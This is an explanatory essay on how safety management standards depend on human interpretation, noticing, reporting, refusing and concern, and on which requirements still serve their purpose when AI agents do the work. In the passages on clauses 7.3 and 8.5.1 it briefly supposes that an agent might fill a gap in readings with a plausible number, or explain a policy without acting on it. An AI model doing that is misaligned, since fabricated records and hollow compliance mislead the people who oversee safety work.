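# How safety management standards rely on human judgement, and what happens when AI agents do the work

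## What are safety management standards, and who do they expect to do the work?

Safety and quality management standards set requirements for how an organisation plans, carries out, checks and improves its work, so that its products are fit for use and nobody gets hurt. The best known is ISO 9001, a quality standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. More than a million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview from ANSI, ISO's American member. The current edition dates from September 2026 and replaces one from 2015. ISO 9001 has no requirements specific to workplace safety, but this section starts with it because the safety standards share much of its structure and many safety engineers work under an ISO 9001 certificate.

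Clause 4.1 of ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the new edition, reads, "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue." ISO had already added this requirement to the old edition in 2024. Jackie Stapleton, who runs a firm that trains auditors, points out that this yes-or-no question doesn't specify what climate change has to be relevant to. Rain, for example, affects someone pouring concrete differently from someone running a data centre. A sensible reader answers the question in light of the previous sentence, which concerns issues that affect the organisation's ability to get the intended results from its quality system.

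People do not always manage this either. Stapleton recounts an audit in which the manager answering the questions was openly sceptical about climate change. The auditor pressed the point, and the two were soon arguing about the climate and had forgotten the quality system. In a comment on Stapleton's article, a reader with decades of experience in environmental auditing replied that the key word is "determine". On that view, an auditor should ask who in the organisation looked into the matter, when and why, and one employee's opinion of climate change proves nothing. The two experienced auditors emphasised different words of the same eleven-word sentence. Both readings are reasonable, and both need a reader who knows what the clause is for. Someone who did not know, or did not care, could type "not relevant" into a form, and little in the sentence's wording would rule that out. The safeguard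 is another sensible reader, the auditor, who has to decide whether the organisation's conclusion is reasonable in its circumstances.

### Standards for organisations, standards for equipment, and procedures

ISO 9001 is a management-system standard, which means it applies to an organisation and the way the organisation runs its work. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* lists dozens of these standards, on subjects including food safety, bribery, cocoa growing, workplace safety (ISO 45001) and artificial intelligence (ISO/IEC 42001). Most of those that contain requirements have a common structure. ISO/IEC's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021), a set of rules that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, gives them identical clause numbers, titles and text, and the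 same core definitions. A company can therefore run its quality, safety and AI systems as one, but a gap in the shared text is a gap in every standard that uses it. The climate requirement spread through the shared text too, and ISO's list includes an amendment to the workplace safety standard headed "Climate action changes".

These standards are also deliberately generic. ISO intends the requirements of ISO 9001 to fit any organisation, whatever its size and whatever it makes, so a bakery and a manufacturer of reactor parts work from the same text. That text cannot contain many specific details, and people in each organisation have to supply them.

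Functional safety standards aim to keep failures in equipment and software from causing harm. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems that protect people, and ISO 26262 adapts its approach to road vehicles. Engineers who follow these standards work out what could go wrong, specify what each protective function must do and how reliably, and show that the design meets the specification. The requirements are far more technical than those of ISO 9001, but they still depend on an orderly organisation. ISO 26262, for example, requires a carmaker or supplier to have a quality management system.

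A procedure is a set of written steps for one task, and a standard operating procedure is one that an organisation has approved for regular use. Companies write their own procedures. ISO 9001 requires a company to work out which processes it needs and to keep documents "to the extent necessary" to support them, but leaves the company to decide what is necessary.

A storage tank shows how the three fit together. Suppose the tank has an automatic valve that stops the inflow before the tank overflows. The engineers who design the valve and its sensor work to IEC 61508. The company that owns the tank has a management system under ISO 45001, which requires it to control hazards and employ competent people. A written procedure on the site lists the steps a technician follows to test the valve twice a year. The designers assume these tests take place when they calculate reliability, and the auditor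 of the management system looks for a record of them. The procedure probably doesn't say what to do if the technician finds a rag stuffed into the sensor housing, but everyone involved expects the technician to remove it and ask how it got there.

### Requirements, audits and certificates

Requirements in ISO standards are written with the word "shall". Under ISO/IEC's *Verbal forms for the expression of provisions* (2011), part of the drafting rules for standards, the word marks requirements "from which no deviation is permitted". Drafters may not write "must" instead, because a reader could then mistake a requirement of the standard for a legal duty. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2025), an earlier draft of the new ISO 9001, also uses the weaker verbs "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. Even a "shall" requirement can be loosely worded.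 For example, an organisation has to consider whether climate change is relevant to it, but it largely decides for itself what counts as relevant.

An audit checks whether an organisation meets its requirements. ISO defines it as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against set criteria. A company can audit itself (a first-party audit), a customer can audit a supplier (second-party), or an independent body can carry out the audit (third-party).

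A third-party audit can lead to certification, meaning a certificate that the organisation conforms to the standard. Certification is possible only for standards that contain requirements, which ISO calls Type A, and not for Type B standards, which consist of guidance. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, includes an example near the front. It states that Adelard, the safety consultancy within NCC Group that did the work, has a quality management system certified to ISO 9001:2015 by the certification body LRQA, and gives the certificate's number. A reader can infer that Adelard has an orderly way of producing reports and that an outsider has examined it. Such a certificate does not show whether the report's conclusions are right, or who or what drafted any given paragraph.

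National accreditation bodies assess the firms that issue certificates. UKAS assesses BSI in Britain, for instance, and COFRAC assesses Bureau Veritas in France. Above them is an international association, Global ACI (2026), which has set a three-year timetable for the move to the new ISO 9001. Accreditation bodies have until 31 March 2027 to prepare, and from 31 March 2028 every new accredited certificate must refer to the 2026 edition. Many certificates in circulation will still be based on the 2015 edition for some time.

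### Executors, competence and AI agents

The executor of a task is whoever or whatever carries it out. At the storage tank, the executor of the valve test is a technician, but it could also be a timer that opens and shuts the valve at night and logs the result.

Standards address the quality of whoever does the work mainly through competence, which ISO defines as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". ERA's *Competence*, a glossary entry from the European Union's rail agency, lists this as one of the terms common to all ISO management-system standards, including ISO 9001, and notes that demonstrated competence is sometimes called qualification. Organisations usually demonstrate competence with evidence of education, training or experience.

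That definition does not mention people, but the surrounding texts often do. *Quality management* (2026), ISO's comparison of the old and new editions of its quality vocabulary, reproduces passages from the 2015 text that describe people as "essential resources" and say that a quality system works best when "all employees" understand and apply the skills their roles need. According to the same passages, an organisation cannot determine all its activities in advance, and even those it prescribes depend on "an understanding of the objectives of the organization". This comes close to stating outright that the system relies on human judgement. ISO has since restructured the material, and the 2026 edition has separate headings for "people aspects" and "emerging technologies".

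Competence matters most where the result is hard to inspect. ISO calls such work a "special process". Welding is the usual example, because a weld can look sound but be weak inside, so the organisation relies on the welder's proven skill instead of an inspection. With people, this works better than the exam alone would justify, because a qualification is evidence of abilities beyond those the examiner tested. A welder who passed the exam will probably also notice that somebody has delivered the wrong steel. It is much less clear that a machine's test score is evidence of abilities that weren't tested.

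An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and acts through software tools. An ordinary script runs the steps a programmer wrote, and a simple chatbot returns text for a person to use or ignore. An agent told to bring the maintenance records up to date will open the database, decide which entries look wrong and change them. Like an employee, it has to interpret the instruction, and it acts directly on that interpretation.

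By late 2026, agents routinely write and test software. In March, NCC Group flagged this use as a particular concern for nuclear sites, and expected off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. It also describes using AI to summarize plant data for operators, predict when a component needs maintenance, and draft safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a plant or system is safe enough to operate. It presents several of these uses as possibilities rather than settled practice. Many of the applications proposed for nuclear plants are in design and maintenance, where someone may be able to check the output before anything depends on it.

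AI is also used inside the equipment itself, for example in a car's vision system. Safety engineers have begun to write documents for that case, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. NCC Group's main worry about this use is that AI applications generally lack a specification of the behaviour people expect from them, which makes the hazards very hard to analyse. An agent that writes the braking software or fills in the test record raises a different problem, because the standards describe that work and their drafters could assume a person would do it.

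### Named, implied and indifferent executors

Some requirements explicitly call for people. ISO 9001 assigns several duties to "top management", which it defines as the "person or group of people who directs and controls an organization". ISO's notes on auditing likewise refer to "people selected to ensure impartiality and objectivity". A company that put an AI agent in either role would depart from the text, and anyone who compared the company's practice with the text could see that.

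Other requirements serve their purpose equally well whether a person or a machine carries them out. For example, the scope of a quality system, which states the products and sites it covers, "shall be available as documented information". A clerk, a script or an AI agent can put the file where people will find it.

The climate requirement belongs to neither group. Its grammatical subject is "the organization", which ISO defines as a person or group of people, but that settles only who bears the duty. The organisation may hand the task to anyone or anything. The requirement implies a person in the sense that its executor must understand why the question is there, though the text does not say so. This is an unstated reliance on judgement, meaning that the requirement achieves its purpose only if the executor supplies sense, care or knowledge that the text does not spell out.

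One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine replacing the person with an executor that does exactly what the text requires and nothing more. If the text names a person, the replacement is a breach. If it makes no difference who or what does the work, nothing is lost. If the text only implies a person, the record looks in order but the requirement's purpose isn't met, so the problem is hard to spot from the paperwork.

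An implied executor is an unstated assumption about whoever does the work. ISO uses "implied" differently, to describe what customers want but don't state. Its definition of a requirement includes needs that are "generally implied" by custom, such as a hotel guest's expectation that the door will lock.

The boundaries are not always clear. Top management must establish a quality policy that is "appropriate to the purpose of the organization", so that clause names a person and also depends on that person's judgement of what is appropriate. A director who signs an agent's draft of the policy without reading it has not exercised that judgement. A requirement that only implies a person can still work if an agent fills that role. If an agent reads the climate sentence as Stapleton does, checks the flood records and asks the insurers what has changed, the requirement's purpose is met.

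The first question is which requirements in these standards achieve their purpose only because whoever does the work supplies something the text leaves out. The second is whether those requirements still achieve their purpose when an AI agent does the work. A careful reader can answer much of the first question from the standards themselves. The answer to the second depends on how people fill such gaps in practice, and on what agents and older kinds of automation have done when they encountered similar gaps.

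## How do people make incomplete procedures work?

A line about rags could be added to the valve-test procedure at the storage tank, but the next technician may find something else the procedure doesn't cover, such as a wasps' nest in the sensor housing or a sensor of a different make. Philosophers, anthropologists and safety researchers have asked whether better writing could close this gap, and most think it couldn't. They give different reasons, and each reason points to something different that whoever carries out the procedure has to supply.

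### Open texture

General words are clear in familiar cases but become unclear beyond them. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, called this open texture in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His classic example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the word alone doesn't settle whether a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a child's electric toy car is one. Standards use many words like "adequate" and "reasonable", which become unclear much sooner than "vehicle" does.

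Hart gives two reasons why drafters can't remove the problem. They don't know every combination of facts that will arise, and they haven't decided what they want to happen in cases they haven't thought of. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted it to be quiet, but hadn't decided how much quiet to give up for children with toy cars. Guidance on interpreting the rule needs interpreting too, because it is also written in general words.

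Hart gives the example of a law that requires an industry to provide "safe systems of work". Some extreme cases are clearly safe or unsafe, but the cases likely to come up in practice lie between them. Another of his examples is the legal duty to take reasonable care. A driver loses almost nothing by stopping, looking and listening where traffic is likely, but the delay matters if a man is bleeding to death on the back seat.

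Hart spent much of the chapter arguing against people who thought rules were useless. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," he wrote. Fixed rules work well where few circumstances would change anyone's mind about the right action, as with killing, or where people mainly need to do the same thing, as with driving on one side of the road. By that test, "isolate the power before opening the housing" can be a firm rule for the technician, but "check that the sensor is in good condition" cannot.

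The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller had objected to an earlier version of the argument in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). Fuller thought that even easy cases are easy only because readers see at once what the rule is for. He imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations and two men arrested under it. One was a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. The other brought a blanket and pillow, but the police arrived before he fell asleep. Only the passenger slept, yet a sensible judge might well fine the man with the blanket. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as insisting that a rule's language can never settle a case by itself. The station example doesn't quite support that strong a claim, because it shows only that a rule's plain meaning can give the wrong result in a case that looks simple.

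The disagreement between Hart and Fuller matters to anyone who gives a rule to a person or AI agent that doesn't understand its purpose. If Hart is right, mistakes should occur mainly in unusual cases, which a supervisor could watch for, but if Fuller is right, they can also occur in cases that look routine.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The procedure doesn't mention the rag in the sensor housing, so the problem is a missing step rather than a borderline case of one of the procedure's words. A step can be missing because nobody thought to write it or because nobody could have written it.

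Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described the second kind of gap. People who ride a bicycle usually can't say how they keep their balance, and some ride perfectly well with a completely wrong theory of it. Polanyi (1962) explains in *Tacit Knowing* that a skilled person relies on many small movements or clues while attending to the whole they add up to, and that attending to the parts spoils the performance. Recognition works in a similar way. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless until they have learned to apply them at the bedside.

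Polanyi argues that instructors can teach skills they can't fully describe, but only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions. To that extent, he writes, "we are, in fact, not defining what he has to do." The pupil finds out something that the teacher couldn't tell him. The reader of a good written procedure fills in what it leaves out in the same way.

Polanyi did not claim that tacit knowledge must stay tacit. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, which may help with training, though a learner still has to find the knack of combining them. Attempts to write such knowledge down for AI agents may therefore capture part of it. Much of what procedures omit isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. For example, any technician could explain why a rag doesn't belong in a sensor housing, but nobody had asked them to.

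### Plans, records and the work itself

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system asked users what they wanted to copy, matched their answers to a plan and displayed the steps one at a time. It then treated whatever users did as progress through the plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) concluded that the plan determined what the machine did but not what the people did. Users had to work out what each instruction meant for the covers and trays in front of them.

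Suchman compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will be able to see it. Likewise, someone writing a procedure can be brief because the reader will be standing at the machine. The 1985 copier she studied could detect only a few physical actions and selections on its screen. Present-day agents can take in far more of their surroundings, so the copier's failures are a poor guide to theirs, but Suchman's account of instructions doesn't depend on the copier.

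Suchman points out that people also use instructions to describe what they did. Once a task has succeeded, they report that they followed the steps and leave out everything else they did. Neither the writer nor the reader of the instructions pays much attention to this extra work while things go smoothly. At the storage tank, the record will show that the valve passed its test whether or not the technician pulled out a rag first. An auditor who reads ten years of such records therefore learns very little about how much the technicians were adding to the procedure.

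Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is how people assume a job should go, from work as done, which is how it actually goes. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomists of the 1950s. Hollnagel considers it impossible in principle to prescribe work precisely, because whoever prescribes it must also assume the conditions in which it will be done. Chip makers and drug manufacturers come closest, by spending heavily to keep their conditions within narrow limits.

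Hollnagel also distinguishes plans people make for themselves from plans they make for others. Someone whose plan for their own morning goes wrong notices and adjusts, but someone who writes a procedure for a distant site may never hear that one of its steps is impossible. Management-system standards are written even further from the work, because an international committee writes them for companies it has never seen, and each company then writes procedures for its technicians.

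Hollnagel doesn't regard every gap between the document and the work as a fault. He advises managers to find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than force the work to fit the document or keep rewriting the document to fit the work. This is sensible, but "acceptable" is as open to interpretation as anything in ISO 9001, so someone still has to decide what it means.

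### Two models of safety rules

In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Andrew Hale and David Borys (2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules, drawing on psychology, ethnography, organisational studies and behavioural economics, and found two conflicting models. In the first, rules are limits that experts devise in advance for fallible people. On this view, a good rule covers every situation, and managers should suppress violations. In the second, rules are resources for skilled workers, who develop local ways of working from experience. Competence is then largely the ability to adapt rules to circumstances.

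The companion paper by Hale and Borys proposes a way of managing rules that draws on both models and centres on monitoring and changing the rules. The people who must follow a rule help to write it and keep it up to date by talking regularly with their supervisors. The rule stays binding, but workers have an official way to object when it doesn't fit the situation.

*Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) cites studies of large organisations in which the volume of rules for complex technologies, such as nuclear power and railways, made the rules less effective. Adding a line about rags is easy, but in a procedure with two hundred such lines, a reader may miss an important one.

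The two models operated side by side in a Dutch air force squadron. For *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 of the squadron's 55 members and collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety, productivity and compliance conflicted. To use land for training, for example, staff had to complete paperwork that took at least two weeks. They learned to fit everything the authorities needed on a single page, which saved a great deal of time and was within the rules, though other routines broke them.

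The commanders treated rules as limits, while the airmen treated them as resources for solving problems, often out of sight. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had tested the airmen's routines for new risks, or that the wider organisation had learned from them. They chose this squadron because it seemed good at improvising, so the study can't show how common or successful such routines are elsewhere. It does show how headquarters could be unable to tell a useful shortcut from a dangerous one, because it sees neither.

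### Working to rule

If written rules depend on this extra effort, output should fall when people withdraw it. Trade unions have used this tactic many times in the form of a work-to-rule, in which employees do only what the rule book and their job descriptions require. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes a long dispute at Caterpillar, the heavy machinery maker. Workers there went back to the procedures the engineers had specified and gave up the quicker methods they had devised on the job, knowing that this would slow production and lower quality.

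British railway unions worked to rule in 1972 and badly disrupted the trains. The government went to court, and in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No. 2)* the Court of Appeal held that the men were breaking their contracts, even though they claimed to be only following the rule book. One of the judges, Lord Justice Roskill, found an implied term that an employee will not obey instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupts the system he is employed to run. British Rail had relied on its employees to interpret the rules sensibly, and this term made doing so a contractual duty.

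This is good evidence that people supply something the rules lack, but it's easy to overinterpret. Employees in a dispute want disruption, so they choose the most obstructive reading they can defend, and many such campaigns also include a ban on overtime. A person or AI agent with no grievance might read the same words more helpfully. A work-to-rule also reduces output, not necessarily safety. If trains run on time only because drivers normally skip some of the checks, the timetable may have been unsafe, and the railway could be safer during the dispute than before it.

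### When local judgement goes wrong

In 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, poured uranium solution into a tank from a bucket. This was quicker than moving it through pipes, as the official rule required, but it put too much uranium in one vessel and started a nuclear chain reaction. Mascini's 2005 study of broken safety rules cites the resulting radiation accident, which caused 49 casualties. The pipes must have seemed unnecessary to anyone who didn't know that too much uranium in one vessel could cause a chain reaction.

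Departures from the rules can also build up slowly. In 1994 American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, who analysed the accident, called the process behind it practical drift. He defined it as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in Leemann, 2011, *Practical drift and writing safety rules*). Each group adapts sensibly to its own conditions while assuming that the others still follow the rules.

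The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after several earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan shows how the engineers investigated the damage, explained it and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Each safe return made a little more damage look normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

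On Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers involved in the Challenger disaster mostly followed NASA's rules, though people often cite it as a story about cutting corners. Their collective judgement went wrong over several years, as the meaning of "acceptable" drifted in the official reviews. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, couldn't quantify his worry and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". NASA's managers wanted quantitative evidence, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the advice. Boisjoly was right, but the formal process had no place for his individual judgement.

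Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes this as a double bind for operators. They can cause an accident by following a procedure that doesn't fit the situation or by changing it incorrectly. Investigators can usually tell which happened, but only after the accident.

Accident reports make adaptation look worse than it is, because investigators search for broken rules after a disaster. Hollnagel complains that almost nobody studies the days when work goes well. But a run of good days proves little about a rare danger, as NASA discovered. The cases suggest local judgement is safest when people know why a rule exists and someone outside the group can see what they have changed. The Tokai workers' shortcut did not account for the reason behind the rule, and the Dutch squadron's routines lacked outside scrutiny.

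### What people supply

People who make an incomplete procedure work contribute at least five things, none of them perfectly reliable.

- Interpretation. They decide what "adequate" or "relevant" means in the case in front of them, using what they know of the rule's purpose.
- Noticing. They see things that no step tells them to look for. Fisher and Chung (2025), in *The eyes and ears of the railway*, interviewed British train drivers about how they judge possible hazards during routine work. People are worse at noticing some dangers than others, and Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, found road-maintenance workers underestimating certain risks whose outcomes were well known.
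- Reporting. They tell someone who can act. This often fails. Speakers in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of an American workshop, warned that rewards for accident-free records can discourage reporting, and that people keep quiet for fear of seeming incompetent or negative.
- Refusing. They stop, or decline an instruction that looks dangerous. The train drivers also described how they respond when company directives go against their expertise. Boisjoly's colleagues objected too, but had no power to make the objection stick.
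- Concern for consequences. They care whether the tank overflows, partly because they or their friends may be standing next to it. Without this, the other four may not happen at all. Employees who work to rule lose none of their skill or knowledge. For as long as the dispute lasts, they stop using it to make the job come out right.

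## Which requirements in management standards depend on a person's judgement?

Management standards rely on people in the same ways that an incomplete procedure does, and ISO's drafting rules make this hard to avoid. ISO/IEC (2021) forbids committees to put product specifications, test methods or performance levels into a management-system standard. ISO 9001 therefore can't state how strong a weld must be or how often a technician should test a valve. The same rules call for text that is both generic and "unambiguous". These aims conflict, and the text usually ends up more generic than unambiguous.

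Many of the resulting requirements use the verb "determine". Five items in clause 4.4.1 of ISO 9001 begin with it, including one about which processes the company needs and another about the criteria for controlling them. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, a draft guide from 2023, warns committees that the verb does not by itself require a written record as evidence. A company may have to think hard about something without having to record it, and if it keeps no record, an auditor would find it difficult to tell whether anyone did the thinking.

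### Knowledge, competence, awareness and production in ISO 9001

The ISO 9001 requirements that most directly concern whoever does the work are organisational knowledge (clause 7.1.6), competence (7.2), awareness (7.3) and control of production (8.5.1). The clause numbers are the same in the 2015 and 2026 editions.

Under the 2015 wording of clause 7.2, a company must work out what competence it needs from the persons whose work affects quality, make sure they have it on the basis of "appropriate education, training, or experience", and keep evidence. Somebody has to decide what is appropriate for each job. The clause concerns persons, so on its face it doesn't apply to an AI agent. A company could apply it by analogy, treating test results as the agent's qualification and past jobs as its experience. That would be sensible, but the evidence could be out of date within months if the supplier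 replaced the model inside the agent, whereas a welder's skills change little in that time.

Clause 7.3 requires people to know the quality policy, the objectives relevant to them, what they contribute and what happens if they don't conform. The 2026 edition adds quality culture and ethical behaviour, which BSI, the British standards body, lists among the main updates. ISO wrote in its 2015 vocabulary that "awareness is attained when people understand their responsibilities" and how their actions serve the organisation's objectives. Of the four clauses, this one comes closest to requiring concern about consequences, because a technician who knows what a stuck valve could do has a reason to worry about a rag that might jam it.

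Advisera's *11 key changes to implement for ISO 9001:2026*, a consultancy's guide, recommends checking whether people can explain what these expectations mean in their own work, because attending a training course doesn't prove awareness. This check is reasonable but imperfect for people, and much weaker for an AI agent, because a language model can explain a quality policy fluently without acting on it. The only way to tell whether it acts on the policy is to examine what it does.

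ISO's note to clause 5.1.1 describes quality culture and ethical behaviour as visible in an organisation's "shared values, attitudes, practices and actions". An agent can share the practices and actions. Whether it has values or attitudes is disputed, but auditors have to infer people's values and attitudes from behaviour too. The bigger difference between agents and people is how newcomers learn the culture. Advisera describes leaders shaping it through daily choices, such as paying for preventive maintenance, and employees copying them. An agent that starts each task with only its instructions and a few files won't know that the site manager once turned down a profitable order on safety grounds unless someone wrote it down. It also won't pick up bad habits from colleagues in person, though it may well copy them from old records.

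Opinions differ on how much the new edition of ISO 9001 changes. ANSI describes the revision as mainly editorial improvements and clarifications that fall short of the advances many people had expected. Trevino, in *The Standard You Stopped Reading In 1996 Just Rewrote Your 2030 Audit*, counts six main changes and says four are about "behavior, judgment, and feedback loops rather than documents". Both can be right, because a few added words about culture and ethics change the text little but require more of the people who apply it. The standard now relies on people slightly more than it did in 2015, while companies are giving more of their work to AI agents.

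Managing organisational knowledge can be split more evenly between people and agents. A company must determine what knowledge its processes need and keep it, and Advisera reads the 2026 edition as requiring the company to apply and share it too. An agent may do this better than people when the knowledge is written down, because it will read records that people neglect. But some knowledge comes from experience, and Advisera suggests that mentoring or supervised practice may preserve it better than written instructions, which is close to Polanyi's view of skill. If an agent takes over the junior technician's tasks, the senior technician has nobody to mentor. Trevino thinks the clause "quietly opens the door" to questions about how companies manage the knowledge in their software, data and AI tools. Those questions should also cover the knowledge a company loses when people no longer practise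 a task.

Clause 8.5.1 requires "controlled conditions" for production, which in the 2015 edition include suitable equipment, the appointment of competent persons and actions to prevent human error. A typical action is to use a fixture that accepts a part only one way round, which would also stop a robot from inserting the part wrongly. Other actions do not prevent an agent's errors. Shorter shifts, for instance, reduce mistakes from tiredness but would not stop an agent from filling a gap in the readings with a plausible number.

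### Workers who take part and workers who leave

In workplace safety, the person who does the work is usually also the person at risk. One aim of BSI's *New work item proposal on Occupational health and safety management*, which led to ISO 45001, was to protect employees and contractors working under an organisation's control. ISO 45001 (2018) accordingly defines a worker as a person.

Clause 5.4 requires the organisation to consult workers and let them participate in the safety system. It particularly emphasises non-managerial workers, who should help to identify hazards and investigate incidents. The organisation must also remove obstacles to participation, such as the fear of reprisals. This assumes that the people closest to a hazard know things about it that their managers don't.

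Suppose the owner of the storage tank gives the valve test to an AI agent that operates the valve remotely and reads the sensor. The agent isn't a worker, so there is nobody to consult about that task. Clause 5.4 names persons, but replacing them doesn't breach it, because the owner only has to consult the workers who remain, most of them in the control room. The technician may benefit, since nobody has to climb the ladder any more. But a year later, none of the workers consulted will have looked at the sensor housing since the change.

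Under Clause 7.3 of ISO 45001, also headed "Awareness", workers must know that they can leave a situation they consider an imminent and serious danger to their life or health, and that the organisation has arrangements to protect them from undue consequences if they do. The worker judges whether the situation is that dangerous. The requirement exists to protect workers, but it is also useful because the job stops when a technician walks off, and a supervisor has to find out why.

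Clause 7.3's requirement about workers removing themselves from danger has no purpose for an AI agent, which has no body to remove. The side effect, that the job stops when the worker leaves, is lost too. Other people, such as a contractor painting a tank at the site, may still need the job to stop. The owner can build a stop rule into the agent. Clause 7.3 doesn't require this, but clause 8.1.2, on reducing risks, may well lead a careful company to do it.

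### The ship's master and the hazard report

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which the International Maritime Organization adopted in 1993, covers most merchant ships on international voyages. Its requirements use the word "should", but the main treaty on ship safety makes them compulsory. The Code is more explicit than most standards about its reliance on people. Its preamble says the end result depends on "the commitment, competence, attitudes and motivation of individuals at all levels".

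Section 5.2 of the Code requires the shipping company to establish that the master (the captain) has the "overriding authority" and the responsibility to make decisions about safety and pollution. A regulation in the same treaty forbids the owner or charterer to stop the master from doing what the master's professional judgement requires for safety of life at sea. These rules explicitly rely on the master's judgement, so a company that put an AI agent in command would be in open breach.

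A harder case is a ship's master who stays in command while agents plan the route, watch the weather and draft the log. The master keeps the authority, but it's of little use unless they still know enough to disagree. A master who depends on agents could lose that knowledge, which is the reverse of the problem before the Challenger launch, when the engineers had the knowledge but lacked the authority. Passing the authority to the agent wouldn't solve this, because "overriding" means that the company can't overrule whoever holds it, and few companies would want an agent they can't overrule.

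Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, covers safety management. Its 2016 edition requires airlines and other service providers to have a process for identifying hazards. It also requires states to set up mandatory reporting systems, and voluntary ones for whatever those don't capture. A voluntary report depends on someone noticing something odd and thinking it worth mentioning. The annex protects these reports from most uses other than safety, so that pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians won't be afraid to file them.

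An agent is in some ways better placed than a person to report hazards, since it doesn't tire of filling in forms and has no career to protect. But it can report only what it recognises as a hazard, and if it recognises thousands, the people who read the reports will struggle to handle them. The provider's duty is to have a reporting process, which it can meet even if no reports come in. Managers would then have to ask whether there were no hazards or nobody noticed them.

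### Is AI only something to manage in ISO/IEC 42001?

ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is the management-system standard for AI, so it's the natural place to look for rules about agents that do an organisation's work. Organisations that provide or use AI systems must assess the systems' risks and possible effects on individuals and societies. They must also compare their safeguards with an annex that covers data, event logs, responsible use and a way for people to report concerns. Throughout, the standard treats AI as something that people manage. Its competence and awareness requirements come from the shared text and concern persons, as in ISO 9001.

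The standard does apply indirectly to an agent that does ordinary work. A company whose agent updates maintenance records is using an AI system. If the company's management system covers that AI system, the company has to assess what could go wrong with it and decide which uses to allow. This is an advantage over ISO 9001, whose shared clauses don't prompt the company to do either.

ISO/IEC 42001, however, is written for people who manage AI, and it has no rule for an agent that carries out the standard's own requirements. A company could tell an agent to write the impact assessment for another AI system, or for itself. The organisation must carry out the assessment and document the result, and a fluent document would satisfy much of that on paper. But the assessment is meant to get someone to work out what happens to, say, a job applicant whose CV the system misreads. An agent may do this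 well, perhaps better than an inattentive compliance officer, but the standard doesn't help anyone tell whether it did.

### What remains when an agent does the task

The table shows what each requirement relies on, and what remains of it if an organisation gives the task to an agent and does nothing else. The entries for production, competence, knowledge and release follow the 2015 wording of ISO 9001.

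| Requirement | What it relies on in a person | What remains if an agent does the task |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001, 4.1: decide whether climate change is relevant | Understanding why the question is there | An answer, which is only as good as the agent's enquiries |
| ISO 9001, 7.1.6: keep and use organisational knowledge | Experience that nobody wrote down | The written part, possibly better used than before |
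| ISO 9001, 7.2: competence | Abilities beyond those the examiner tested | Results for the tasks somebody tested |
| ISO 9001, 7.3: awareness, including culture and ethics | Concern for the consequences | The policy in the agent's instructions, and an ability to explain it |
| ISO 9001, 8.5.1: controlled conditions | Care, and attention to things between the steps | The specified controls, minus those that work only on people |
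| ISO 9001, 8.6: trace each release to the person who authorised it | Willingness to answer for a decision | A breach, or a person who signs what the agent decided |
| ISO 45001, 5.4: participation | First-hand knowledge of the hazard and a stake in it | Consultation with fewer workers, further from the hazard |
| ISO 45001, 7.3: leaving danger | Fear of injury and the nerve to walk off | Nothing, unless someone adds a stop rule |
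| ISM Code, 5.2: the master's authority | Professional judgement, and courage to defy the company | The authority, with less knowledge behind it |
| ICAO Annex 19: hazard reporting | Noticing, and willingness to speak up | Reports of whatever the agent recognises as a hazard |
| ISO/IEC 42001: impact assessment | Imagination about the people affected | A document of uncertain quality |
| ISO 9001, 7.1.5: calibrate instruments on schedule | Punctuality | All of it, if someone has set the intervals and limits |
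| ISO 9001, 7.5.3: control documents | Tidiness | All of it |
| ISO 9001, 8.5.2: identify and trace products | Accuracy | All of it, and probably with fewer slips |

The requirements in the last three rows apply unchanged when AI agents do the work. They describe clerical work with a clear right answer, much of which software was doing long before agents. An organisation that replaces people in this work loses nothing the standard was meant to secure, and may well benefit.

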